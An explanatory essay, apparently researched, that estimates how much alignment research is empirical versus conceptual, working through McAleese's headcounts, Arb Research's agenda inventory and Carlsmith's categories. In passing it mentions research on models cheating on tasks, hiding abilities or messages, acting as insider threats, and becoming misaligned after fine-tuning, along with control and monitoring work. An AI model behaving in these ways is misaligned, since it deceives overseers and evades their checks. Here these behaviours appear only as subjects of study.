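# Estimating how alignment research divides between empirical and conceptual work

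## What is counted and what the labels mean

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of it is experimental work, in which researchers train a language model, question it, or examine its internal workings. Some of it is conceptual work, which consists of arguments, definitions and proofs, often about systems that nobody has built yet. People who follow the field often say that it is mostly experiments, or that too few people do conceptual work. These are claims about quantities, so in principle somebody could check them by counting.

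There is no official count of alignment researchers to check estimates against, and the people who have tried to count researchers mostly recorded employers or topics, not methods. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) listed organisations and estimated how many researchers each one had, to gauge how neglected the field was. His tables don't separate the people who run experiments from the people who don't. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual inventory of the field, sorts work mainly by subject (such as removing dangerous knowledge from models or testing whether they hide their abilities) and adds a tag for method where it has one. One reader of *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, a guide to the main approaches, asked how researchers, research hours and philanthropic money divide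 between those approaches.

Any estimate of how alignment research divides between empirical and conceptual work has to rely on counts that other people made for other purposes. The result depends on what counts as alignment research, where the line falls between empirical and conceptual work, and whether the unit is people, papers or dollars.

### Where the field stops

Researchers disagree about what "alignment research" means. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) calls the concept fairly confused and explains why sorting research by its effects doesn't work. One reason is that a single technique can have several effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, makes models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Another reason is that researchers disagree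 about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is harder are more likely to see most existing work as useless or harmful. Ngo also classes most machine-learning research as "applications research", which improves performance in a narrow domain, rather than as alignment or "capabilities" research (work on making AI more able in general). He therefore thinks some of the ratios of alignment to capabilities researchers in circulation are very misleading.

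Defining the field by intention, as work *meant* to make systems pursue their designers' goals, partly avoids this problem. Work on human feedback then counts even if it also makes models more useful. But whoever does the counting has to take researchers' word for what they intend, or guess.

Most of the available counts cover something wider, usually "technical AI safety", and they don't agree on what that is.

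- Arb Research means technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. That includes alignment, but also "control", which is the design of safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to get around them.
- McAleese treats AI safety and AI alignment as the same thing, work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. His technical category takes in both machine-learning work and conceptual research, and leaves out governance and policy.
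- Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, go much further out. Their largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, which is a reliability problem that plenty of engineers work on without ever thinking about alignment.

A conceptual share depends on the total used as its denominator. Three conceptual researchers are 30% of a group of ten alignment researchers. If those ten belong to a technical safety staff of thirty, and the other twenty all run experiments, the same three people are 10% of the staff. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't notice the change in denominator could mistake the difference for a decline in the conceptual share.

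### Empirical work, conceptual work and formal theory

Empirical work is research whose main conclusions rest on experiments with AI systems or observations of them. Conceptual work is research whose main conclusions rest on argument, definitions, models or proofs. Formal theory is the part of conceptual work that states and proves mathematical results.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), cites examples of each kind of work. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them a bit further) on insecure computer code, and the models became notably misaligned. This work is empirical because its conclusion rests on what the models did. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues analysed how training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with goals its trainers did not intend. This work is conceptual because they reasoned about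 how such a model could arise without having one to study. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. This work is formal theory because they defined a criterion mathematically and proved theorems about it.

The words "main conclusions" matter because nearly every experimental paper contains some argument, and conceptual papers sometimes contain a small experiment. Carlsmith classifies a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, on building up oversight of AI systems in steps, as conceptual research but notes that it reports a few toy results.

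The two-way split is older than any of the counts now in wide use. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) uses it in the title, but pairs "conceptual" with "applied" rather than "empirical". "Applied" suggests research that somebody can use, while "empirical" refers only to what the conclusions are based on. An experiment done purely out of curiosity about how a network stores facts is empirical but not applied in the everyday sense.

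### Three ways to draw the line

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify each paper by where its primary conclusions come from. They call a paper theoretical if its conclusions come from theoretical analysis, mathematical proof, philosophical argument, a literature review, or a conceptual framework without empirical validation. They call it applied if its conclusions come from empirical evidence and data.

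This is close to the ordinary distinction between conceptual and empirical work, except that a literature review counts as theoretical even when everything it reviews is an experiment. A survey of two hundred studies of how people trick chatbots into breaking their rules would count as theoretical, even if it contained no proofs or philosophy.

The two authors also word the test differently in the caption to their results chart, where they contrast papers that give only theoretical results, without significant empirical testing, with papers that sufficiently evaluate the system they propose. The two wordings will agree for most papers, but they can conflict when a paper proves a theorem and then tests it at length, because its primary conclusion is still the theorem but the testing is significant. Such papers could have been counted in either category.

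Ngo wanted to identify research that helps prevent misalignment, not to separate experiments from arguments. He chose two features, attention to the worst case and an effort to understand what goes on inside a model rather than how it behaves. His table has three rows (engineering, behaviourist science, cognitivist science) and three columns (average case, pessimistic case, worst case). The terms "behaviourist" and "cognitivist" come from psychology, where behaviourists held that only outward behaviour could be studied scientifically and cognitivists later returned to studying the mind. Ngo places the scaling-up of models in the top left corner and agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, in the bottom right. He defines alignment research as whatever lies near the bottom right, but says the exact placement of each subfield is subjective.

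Arb Research turned the rows of that table into tags for research agendas, and credits them to Ngo. There are four of these approach labels:

- engineering: iterating over a model's outputs
- behavioural: understanding the relation between inputs and outputs
- cognitive: understanding the algorithms inside the model
- maths/philosophy: providing concepts for the other approaches

Ngo's own table has no row for maths/philosophy, the label that a person looking for conceptual work would use. Ngo puts agent foundations, which is mostly definitions and theorems, in the cognitivist row with mechanistic interpretability, which is mostly experiments that try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Counting by Ngo's original rows would therefore mix conceptual and empirical work.

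The four labels allow a rough split if maths/philosophy is counted as conceptual and the other three as empirical. This split probably misses some conceptual work. For example, Arb Research labels the agenda "Aligning what?" as behavioural and cognitive, but the agenda's listed outputs include Ngo's *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, which is theoretical. Some agendas have two labels, as that one does, and others have none, such as chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour).

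Carlsmith uses yet another division, based on how people evaluate research. He asks which parts of alignment research AI systems could safely take over, and he thinks the answer depends on how well people can judge the results. In "number go up" domains, evaluators check whether a crisp metric has improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what he calls normal science, they can draw on experiments and predictions, or on checking mathematics. In conceptual research they can't rely mainly on any of these, and have to think and argue about the work instead. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment work under normal science and calls it "empirical alignment research". Under conceptual research he lists threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to cause harm), overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can test yet.

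On this view, the skill that goes into producing research doesn't affect whether it counts as conceptual. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith says it would not count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics.

The same idea can therefore belong to different categories at different times. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. Carlsmith lists the proposal as conceptual, but says it would have counted as empirical if someone had proposed it when an experiment could test it right away. A census that uses his distinction would have to set a date at which to classify each item.

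Proofs cause the other difficulty. Carlsmith says in a footnote that alignment work whose results people can check by formal methods is neither conceptual, in his sense, nor empirical. Yet his list of conceptual research includes the 2016 work by Garrabrant and colleagues, which is full of theorems. He explains that much of the value of such work is supposed to lie in the formalisation, meaning the choice of a mathematical definition for an intuitive idea. No proof can show that the definition captures the idea. So a single paper often combines conceptual decisions about what to prove with proofs that don't count as conceptual.

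The table applies the three approaches to four kinds of work. None of these writers classified this exact list, so most of the placements are inferences from the definitions.

| Work | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Arb Research's labels, after Ngo | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof about an idealised agent | Theoretical | Maths/philosophy (cognitivist in Ngo's own table) | The proof is not conceptual; the choice of formalisation is |
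| A threat model argued in prose | Theoretical | Maths/philosophy, as the nearest fit | Conceptual |
| A benchmark with test results for current models | Applied | Behavioural | Empirical |
| An experimental interpretability study | Applied | Cognitive | Empirical |

Where the line between empirical and conceptual work is drawn matters mainly for formal theory and hardly at all for benchmarks and interpretability. One exception is a benchmark proposed without running any model on it, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably count as theoretical. If half of a field's non-experimental papers are mathematical, no longer counting them as conceptual could halve the conceptual share even though the research itself hasn't changed. Reporting formal theory as a separate category lets readers decide where to count it.

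A more basic objection to all such lines is that empirical work also involves conceptual thinking. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong told Carlsmith that he was missing how "load-bearing" conceptual progress is in normal science. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because somebody has to work out what a measurement means, and Carlsmith himself grants that experimenters must interpret their results. But a label for a whole paper or person doesn't record that thinking, so even if few papers are labeled conceptual, the empirical ones may contain a good deal of conceptual work.

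### People, papers and money

Suppose everyone agreed on the field and on the line. The share would still depend on the unit.

In an invented example, a research group has ten people, all working on alignment. Two do only conceptual work, six do only experiments, and two spend half their time on each. In one year the group publishes eight papers, one of which is conceptual. Each person costs $200,000, and computing for the experiments costs another $2 million.

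| Unit | Conceptual part of the total | Conceptual share |
|---|---|---|
| People who do only conceptual work | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Full-time equivalents | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| People who do any conceptual work | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Papers | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Spending | $0.6 million of $4 million | 15% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, and every one of them is correct.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. McAleese gives the standard example of two researchers who each work 20 hours a week and together count as one FTE. People who divide their time between kinds of research can be counted the same way. In the invented group, the two people who split their week each add half an FTE to conceptual work, which brings its total to three. This method, called fractional counting, divides a person,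 paper or grant among categories in proportion. It is the right rule for measuring how researchers spend their working time, but it requires knowing how each person's week divides, which is rarely public.

The usual substitute is a primary label, which gives each person, paper or grant exactly one category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's test is of this type because it is based only on a paper's primary conclusions. Two of the ten people split their time evenly and so have no clear primary label. The conceptual share is 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on how the counter assigns them.

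Exact ties are probably rare, and lopsided splits distort the estimate more. Suppose ten researchers each spend 70% of their time on experiments and 30% on conceptual work. Fractional counting gives a conceptual share of 30%, but under primary labels all ten count as empirical and the share is zero. The errors don't cancel because all ten lean the same way.

Researchers can also be counted in every category that applies to them. In the invented group, 40% would then count as doing conceptual work and 80% as doing experiments, for a total of 120%. These percentages show how many people do any work of each kind, not how they divide their effort. Arb Research lets people and work appear under more than one agenda, so adding up its staff estimates could count the same researcher twice. The estimates are also wide, commonly a range such as 10 to 50 FTEs.

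Paper counts measure what a group publishes, and groups publish at different rates. In the example, three FTEs of conceptual work yield one paper, while seven FTEs of experiments yield seven. Conceptual work could instead yield more papers per FTE in a group whose theorists write short notes and whose experimenters spend a year on each study. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a paper. Arb Research includes blog posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, but say that a complete analysis would have to cover them.

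A research agenda is a line of work spanning several papers or groups that share methods or aims. Agendas are easy to list, but counting them can mislead because each one counts once whatever its size. Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 FTEs work on testing whether models can hide messages in their text, and more than 100 on testing what models are capable of. In the invented group, suppose the two full-time theorists each pursue their own agenda, the two part-timers help with one of these, and all the experiments belong to a single shared agenda. Two of the three agendas, or 67%, are then conceptual, although conceptual work takes up 30% of the group's time.

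Counting grants has a similar weakness. If one funder supports the whole group with a single $4 million grant, and the funder's database allows one label per grant, the label will presumably be "empirical" and the conceptual share will be zero. Dividing the grant between the two labels gives a conceptual share of 30% by staff time or 15% by spending.

Computing accounts for the entire gap between those two figures. Without the $2 million for experiments, conceptual work would take $600,000 of $2 million, which is 30% and matches the FTE figure. Spending is a reasonable measure of what funders buy but a poor measure of what researchers do. The split by spending is also likely to shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice of method. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing than capabilities research does, but that this could change quickly if researchers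 had to experiment with the initial training of large models. If the invented group's computing bill doubled to $4 million, its conceptual share by spending would fall from 15% to 10%, even though the same ten people were doing the same work.

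## Headcounts built from lists of organisations

McAleese, a software engineer, estimated the size of the technical AI safety field in September 2022 and again in September 2025, and had published no newer estimate by mid-June 2026. His 2025 table assigns every organisation a category, so readers can work out a rough split between empirical and conceptual work, though neither estimate includes one.

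### How the count works

McAleese explains the procedure in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and in his replies to readers.

1. He lists organisations that work on technical AI safety. In 2025 he found them with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.
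2. He guesses how many FTEs each organisation has. He looks at its team page, at LinkedIn, and at what it has published and who was involved, and then settles on what he calls an "intuitive guess".
3. He gives each organisation one category, such as "interpretability" or "agent foundations". The 2022 edition didn't have this step.
4. He adds up the staff of all the organisations active in each year and fits a growth curve to the totals.

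The 2025 curve is exponential, with FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. If FTEs kept growing at that rate, there would be about 730 by September 2026. The curve describes only the total, so it can't show how many of the new people will do empirical rather than conceptual work.

The split depends much more on the staffing guesses. In 2022 McAleese gave each guess a 95% confidence interval and a rating of how sure he was. For example, he put Anthropic at 15 FTEs, with a range of 5 to 40 and low confidence. The 2025 table has no ranges or ratings, although some of its entries must be much less reliable than others.

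### The 2022 estimate

In 2022 McAleese listed 21 organisations and research groups, plus a row called "Other", and estimated a total of 277 technical FTEs, which he rounded to 300. Most other estimates of technical staff from that year were between 100 and 200. He got his range of 99 to 558 by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, so the true total could be near either end only if nearly every guess were wrong in the same direction. The range is therefore probably too wide for the organisations he listed, though he warned that he had probably missed some.

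He labels two of the organisations as conceptual in his later table. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on agent foundations, had 10 FTEs in 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research, had 2. That makes 12 of 277, or 4%. His ranges for the two add up to between 7 and 25 people, or 3% to 9% of the same total.

He originally put MIRI's figure at 15, then cut it to 10 after readers commented on the post. That correction alone lowers the conceptual share from 6% to 4%.

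The "Other" row, which has 80 people or 29% of the total, matters even more. It includes independent researchers, graduate students and people in training programmes. McAleese compiled it from authors who had posted over six months on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. An earlier version counted many of them twice because they also worked at organisations on the list. After a reader pointed this out, he checked each author and removed those who worked at a listed organisation.

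McAleese did not sort these 80 people by the kind of work they do. One of them was John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works largely on theory and who had posted far more than anyone else in that period. If half of the 80 did conceptual work, the conceptual share in 2022 would be 19% instead of 4%. Half is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one, since McAleese found these people through a forum where much of the writing is argument.

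### The split in the 2025 table

The 2025 total is 604 active technical FTEs. The last row of McAleese's table gives a different number, 645, which doesn't match the rows above it. They add up to 629, and taking out three groups with a closure date of 2024 leaves 604. Both of these figures agree with his text. The 645 is probably left over from an earlier version in which Apart Research, an organisation that runs research hackathons, appeared twice. A reader spotted the duplicate and McAleese said he would remove it. (His text also still refers to 70 organisations, 67 of them active, but the table has 69 rows and 66 active ones.)

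McAleese published charts by category but no split between empirical and conceptual work. The totals below are arithmetic on the rows for active organisations.

| Category in the 2025 table | Organisations | FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical AI safety research | 15 | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% |
| Evals (tests of what models can and will do) | 3 | 100 | 17% |
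| LLM safety (safety of large language models) | 14 | 82 | 14% |
| RL safety (safety of reinforcement learning) | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Forecasting; chain-of-thought monitoring | 2 | 9 | 1% |
| Agent foundations; theoretical AI safety research | 4 | 12 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary; multi-agent; value learning; provably safe AI; brain-like AGI; lock-in risk | 8 | 28 | 5% |

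McAleese writes in the post that miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability are the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. That is right for organisations, but these sums show more FTEs in evals than in LLM safety. Half of the evals staff work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The most clearly conceptual groups are tiny. Three are labelled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. ARC, with 4, is the only one under "theoretical AI safety research". Together the four have 12 FTEs, or 2% of the total.

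Six other categories might contain conceptual work: interdisciplinary research (10 FTEs), alignment among several AI systems (11), learning human values (3), AI with mathematical safety guarantees (1), the safety of brain-like AI (1), and the risk that AI locks a society into bad values or institutions (2). Including all of them brings the total to 40 FTEs, or about 7%. This is a high estimate for conceptual work because the categories are defined by topic rather than method. Research labelled "multi-agent alignment", for instance, can consist of theorems about games or experiments with trained agents.

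The miscellaneous category is the largest source of uncertainty. McAleese says it consists mostly of empirical research, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) or scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). But he also uses it for groups that are hard to classify. Of its 190 FTEs, 78 belong to MATS, Apart Research, and two hubs that host researchers, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety. People at these organisations can work on almost anything. The category also includes Roman Yampolskiy, an academic best known for arguing that people could not control a superintelligent system. That argument is conceptual work by any of the usual definitions.

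Each tenth of the miscellaneous category that is conceptual adds 19 FTEs, or about 3 percentage points, to the conceptual share. One tenth would raise the wider figure from 7% to 10%. If "mostly empirical" means that more than half of the staff do empirical work, the conceptual share could be as high as 22%. The table is therefore compatible with a conceptual share anywhere from 2% to 22%, even if all the staffing guesses are correct.

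Changing the denominator makes less difference here. McAleese told a reader that his list covers misuse as well as misalignment. Someone interested only in alignment might leave out evals, AI security and forecasting, which together have 126 FTEs. The 12 clearly conceptual FTEs would then be 2.5% of the remaining 478.

Comparing 2025 with 2022 is also risky because the later table has no "Other" row. It lists Yampolskiy and Steven Byrnes as one-person organisations but doesn't include Wentworth. If it had an "Other" row like the one in 2022, with 80 people and half of them doing conceptual work, the conceptual share for 2025 would be 8% instead of 2%.

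### What happened when MIRI left the list

McAleese gives MIRI a closure year of 2024 in his technical table, so its 10 FTEs don't count towards the 604. MIRI did not shut down, and his table of non-technical organisations lists it as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs and a starting year of 2024. The closure year seems to mark MIRI's move from technical research to advocacy.

Putting the 10 FTEs back would raise the clearly conceptual part from 12 of 604 (2.0%) to 22 of 614 (3.6%). The category is so small that one organisation's change of plan cut its FTEs by almost half. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, also has 10 FTEs in the table, and if it had closed instead, the conceptual share would have stayed at 3.6%.

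MIRI's departure explains only part of the recent fall. The rows active in 2023 add up to 522 FTEs, of which the clearly conceptual groups, including MIRI, had 22, or 4.2%. Organisations that started in 2024 or 2025 added 107 FTEs, none under agent foundations or theoretical research. That growth alone would have lowered the share to 3.5%. MIRI's exit then lowered it to 1.9%, and the closure of two groups without a conceptual label reduced the total, which raised the share to 2.0%.

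It is less clear how much conceptual research stopped when MIRI's technical work did. Some of the researchers may have kept working on the same problems elsewhere, and McAleese's method would not count anyone who did so outside the organisations on his list.

### What readers objected to

Several readers thought the figures for the large AI companies were too low. The 2025 table has 40 FTEs at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one commenter on LessWrong believed that DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications and had tried to count only teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be underestimating, because both companies had grown quickly and because many other employees might work on safety some of the time. (Glass.ai, a business intelligence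 firm, later identified 119 safety staff at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, and Anthropic called even that too low.)

The conceptual share depends more on what the missing people do than on how many of them there are. Suppose McAleese missed half the staff at both companies, so the table should have 70 more FTEs. If all 70 run experiments, the clearly conceptual share falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, a change too small to notice given the quality of the data. If 7 of the 70 do conceptual work, the share rises to 2.8%.

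On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, made a more general complaint about *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The reader said that McAleese was measuring the number of people who work at AI safety organisations, and so missed many Chinese groups and plenty of academics who work on safety without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. The reader also put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, whereas McAleese estimated 10 in 2025 and 25 in 2022.

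McAleese agreed with the main point. He gave the example of someone who considers themselves a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmark testing and new alignment methods, whom his count would miss. That person is an experimenter, but the count could just as easily miss a mathematician or philosopher who writes about alignment from an ordinary university department, so it's hard to say whether this error understates the empirical or the conceptual share.

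Another objection was that the 2025 growth curve overstates past headcounts, because it assumes that each organisation has always had its current staff. Google DeepMind started in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the table, so the curve gives it 30 safety researchers in 2010. A commenter remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the curve showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his number was too high. His 2022 table confirms the overestimate, since it lists 15 FTEs at Anthropic and 4 at Apart Research, whereas the 2025 curve gives them 40 and 30 for that year.

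This doesn't affect the 2025 split, but it makes earlier ones unreliable. The rows for organisations active in 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, and MIRI's 10 are 18% of that. In 2022 McAleese assumed that organisations grow in a straight line from almost nothing to their current size. Applying that assumption to the 2025 rows gives about 25 FTEs for 2015, which fits the commenter's memory much better. MIRI then has between 6 and 7 of them, or 26%. The conceptual share falls steeply between 2015 and 2025 under either assumption about growth, but the size of the fall depends on which one is used.

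One commenter noticed that the revisions to past years were all upward. McAleese's 2022 model estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 model estimated more than 100 for the same year. The commenter suspected that McAleese kept finding people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, many others would still be missing from the current count, and it might be too low by 50% to 100%.

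McAleese attributed the change to including more organisations and dropping the assumption of straight-line growth. For 2016, the second reason seems enough to explain the change. The 2025 rows active in 2016 add up to 108 FTEs, but only to about 34 with straight-line growth, which is under 50 again. So the revision for 2016 is weak evidence of a large undercount today.

The count could still be missing people, for the reasons the other readers gave. If the true total were 50% higher and all the missing people were empirical researchers, the clearly conceptual share would fall to 1.3%. If one in ten of the missing people did conceptual work, the share would rise to about 5%.

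### One label for a whole organisation

McAleese gives each organisation a single primary label, which is even cruder than giving one to each person. He counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, whatever they work on. He told a reader that the people he included at the big companies were, for example, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, but his table doesn't count that team towards interpretability because DeepMind's label is "miscellaneous".

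Confusing two kinds of experimental work doesn't change the empirical share, but giving an organisation an empirical label overstates that share if some of its staff do conceptual work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, the oversight method that Carlsmith classes as conceptual, yet OpenAI's whole safety staff is listed under LLM safety. Timaeus and Simplex, which have 10 FTEs between them, are both labelled "interpretability". Timaeus builds on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and Simplex on computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, though both also run experiments. If half of their work is theory, that adds 5 conceptual FTEs to the original 12.

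The mistake can also go the other way, when a theoretical group runs experiments, but that would change the estimate much less. Only 12 FTEs have a clearly conceptual label, so even if all of them turned out to be experimenters, the conceptual share would fall by at most 2 points. If the other 592 FTEs in the table spent just 5% of their time on conceptual work, the true share would be about 7%, and at 10% it would be about 12%.

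The technical table may leave out some conceptual work. In 2022 a commenter checking for double-counting looked at who had written that year's top Alignment Forum posts. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. McAleese listed Open Philanthropy as non-technical, and did so again in 2025, with 15 FTEs. He splits some organisations, such as OpenAI, between his technical and non-technical tables, but not Open Philanthropy. A researcher who writes threat models there, or at a policy institute he treats the same way, therefore counts as non-technical. Counting ten such people as conceptual researchers would raise the conceptual share from 2.0% to 3.6%, as much as putting MIRI back would.

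## Inventories of research agendas

An inventory of research agendas can avoid one weakness of McAleese's table, which puts everyone at Anthropic under a single heading. Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research have compiled one every year since 2023. For most agendas, they estimate how many FTEs work on it, list some of the year's papers and posts, and label its approach. They don't publish a conceptual share, but readers can calculate one from any of these. For the 2025 edition, that share ranges from under 1% to about 16%, depending on what they add up.

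### Three editions

The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300, and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research says the jump happened because the field grew and the team looked harder, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. The most recent edition, from 2025, covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. On the same timetable, a 2026 edition would come out no earlier than December 2026, though a team member told a reader that they were thinking of updating the list continuously instead.

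The share of theoretical agendas is not comparable across editions, because the team redraws the agendas each time. For 2025 they replaced the top-level split between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" work on a model's behavior and "white-box" work on its internals. They also say the agendas are now less "charisma-based" and depend more on the type of solution.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) had a separate entry, "Altair agent foundations", for the group that Alex Altair later named Dovetail. The 2025 edition lists Altair and four colleagues among the eight names under a general entry, "Agent foundations". This change lowers a count of theoretical agendas by one, although the group was still working.

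### How the team built the 2025 edition

The team took as candidates every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and added the papers of about 120 safety researchers. They also included all posts on the Alignment Forum, all LessWrong posts filed under AI, other people's reading lists, several conference pages and a year of Twitter. The team filtered out papers on sequence indexing, which appeared in searches for "alignment" because they use the word in another sense.

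They began by collecting links by hand, then wrote software to do it after about 300. A language model filtered the links for relevance and proposed an agenda for each. This left systematic gaps, so people reviewed and reclassified the filtered links and added many more. The filter was deliberately set to keep doubtful links, but a paper it wrongly rejected would be restored only if somebody happened to think of it.

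Arb Research gives inconsistent totals. It puts the raw collection at over 3,000 links in one place, 3,300 in another and over 2,000 in a third, and the number included at either about 800 or about 700. The lists under the agendas add up to 772 entries, and those under the AI companies add another 54. Many papers appear more than once, so 700 may be closer to the number of distinct papers.

The team split about 70 agendas among its members, who spent around two hours on each. They say they specialize in almost none of the material. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. The team also tried to get an AI system to derive the agendas from the papers, but the results weren't very good, so the team used its own judgement to decide what counts as one agenda.

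Their account of the methods doesn't explain how they estimated the FTEs. They call the approach labels their best guess at the kind of work an agenda mainly involves.

### Adding up the sections

The totals below are sums of the entries in the 2025 edition. Iterative alignment has six parts but counts as one agenda here, since it has one FTE estimate. Where the team wrote "100+" or ">500", the sums use 100 or 500, so the true upper totals could be higher. Five agendas have no estimate and add nothing to the FTE column.

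| Section | Agendas | FTEs | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety, including training data and goal robustness | 20 | 811–1,415 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 384–934 | 202 | 26% |
| Evals | 12 | 361–690 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 14–73 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first (alignment among many people and AI systems) | 6 | 40–65 | 62 | 8% |
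| Make AI solve it (using AI systems to align or supervise others) | 5 | 20–80 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction (designs meant to give assurances) | 3 | 12–115 | 13 | 2% |
| Total | 69 | 1,642–3,372 | 772 | 100% |

The Theory section is the obvious place to look for conceptual work. It includes agent foundations, "tiling agents" (research on how a system could modify itself and keep its goals), two agendas on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), and one on whether different minds divide the world into the same concepts. The project's website lists the same nine agendas and 65 outputs on its *Theory* page.

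Theory has 8.4% of the listed outputs but only 0.9% to 2.2% of the FTEs when the low totals are compared with each other and the high totals with each other. Its share of FTEs would be 0.4% if Theory were at the bottom of its range and everything else at the top, and 4.3% in the opposite case.

These figures leave out agent foundations, the best-known agenda in the section, because it has no FTE estimate. McAleese counts 8 FTEs at organisations labelled agent foundations. Adding them would bring Theory to between 22 and 81 FTEs, or 1.3% to 2.4% of the total, though some of the 8 may already be included in the estimates for other Theory agendas.

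Four large entries account for at least 800 FTEs between them. Arb Research estimates over 500 for iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its output, and 100 or more each for red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), capability evaluations and safeguards. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes safeguards as layers of defence, such as classifiers and monitors, that run alongside a model. The lowest estimate for the smallest of the four entries is higher than the highest estimate for the whole Theory section.

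The 500 figure for iterative alignment is the least reliable of these numbers. Arb Research says it is right "in some sense" and refers to the post-training teams at most AI companies. Those teams turn a raw model into a usable product, and much of their work has little to do with preventing misalignment. Without iterative alignment, Theory has 1.2% to 2.5% of the FTEs. Someone interested only in alignment might also exclude the Evals section, which would raise Theory's share to between 1.8% and 3.3% of FTEs and 12% of outputs.

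### Why theory has more papers than people

The gap between 8% of outputs and 1% or 2% of FTEs is large enough to matter. Among agendas with an FTE estimate, those under Theory list 0.8 to 3.9 outputs per FTE, and the others list 0.2 to 0.4.

The lists are headed "some outputs", and the safeguards agenda has only six of them for over 100 FTEs. It seems more likely that the team listed a small sample of what the biggest agendas produced and most of what they found from the smallest than that theorists publish more often. If so, 8% overstates both Theory's share of published work and its share of researchers.

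Repeated entries and non-papers have the opposite effect, lowering Theory's share. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 57 papers under red-teaming, nearly as many as in all of Theory. The red-teaming list includes the auditing tool Petri twice, a study of AI agents as insider threats twice, and a funder's description of research it would like to fund. The list for capability evaluations includes Petri again, two other papers twice each, and a call for grant applications. Removing 100 such entries from sections other than Theory would raise Theory's share from 8.4% to 9.7%.

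The count of 65 outputs in the Theory section is also imprecise. One is a retrospective on a fellowship, and another is a LessWrong category page that gathers many posts but counts as one output. At least three also appear in other sections, including Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

### Conceptual work outside the Theory section

Sections other than Theory also contain conceptual work. Most of "Multi-agent first" is about questions such as whose values an AI system should follow and whether a single agent is the right thing to align. Two agendas under "Safety by construction" also rest largely on argument. One is to build an AI system that models the world but doesn't act in it, and the other is to find ways to copy the brain's social instincts. Adding these two agendas and everything under "Multi-agent first" except its entry on tools gives 123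 outputs (16%) and between 46 and 138 FTEs (2.8% to 4.1%).

That is a generous count. For example, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" has 12 outputs, and several appear from their titles to be experiments in which language models negotiate, cooperate or play games.

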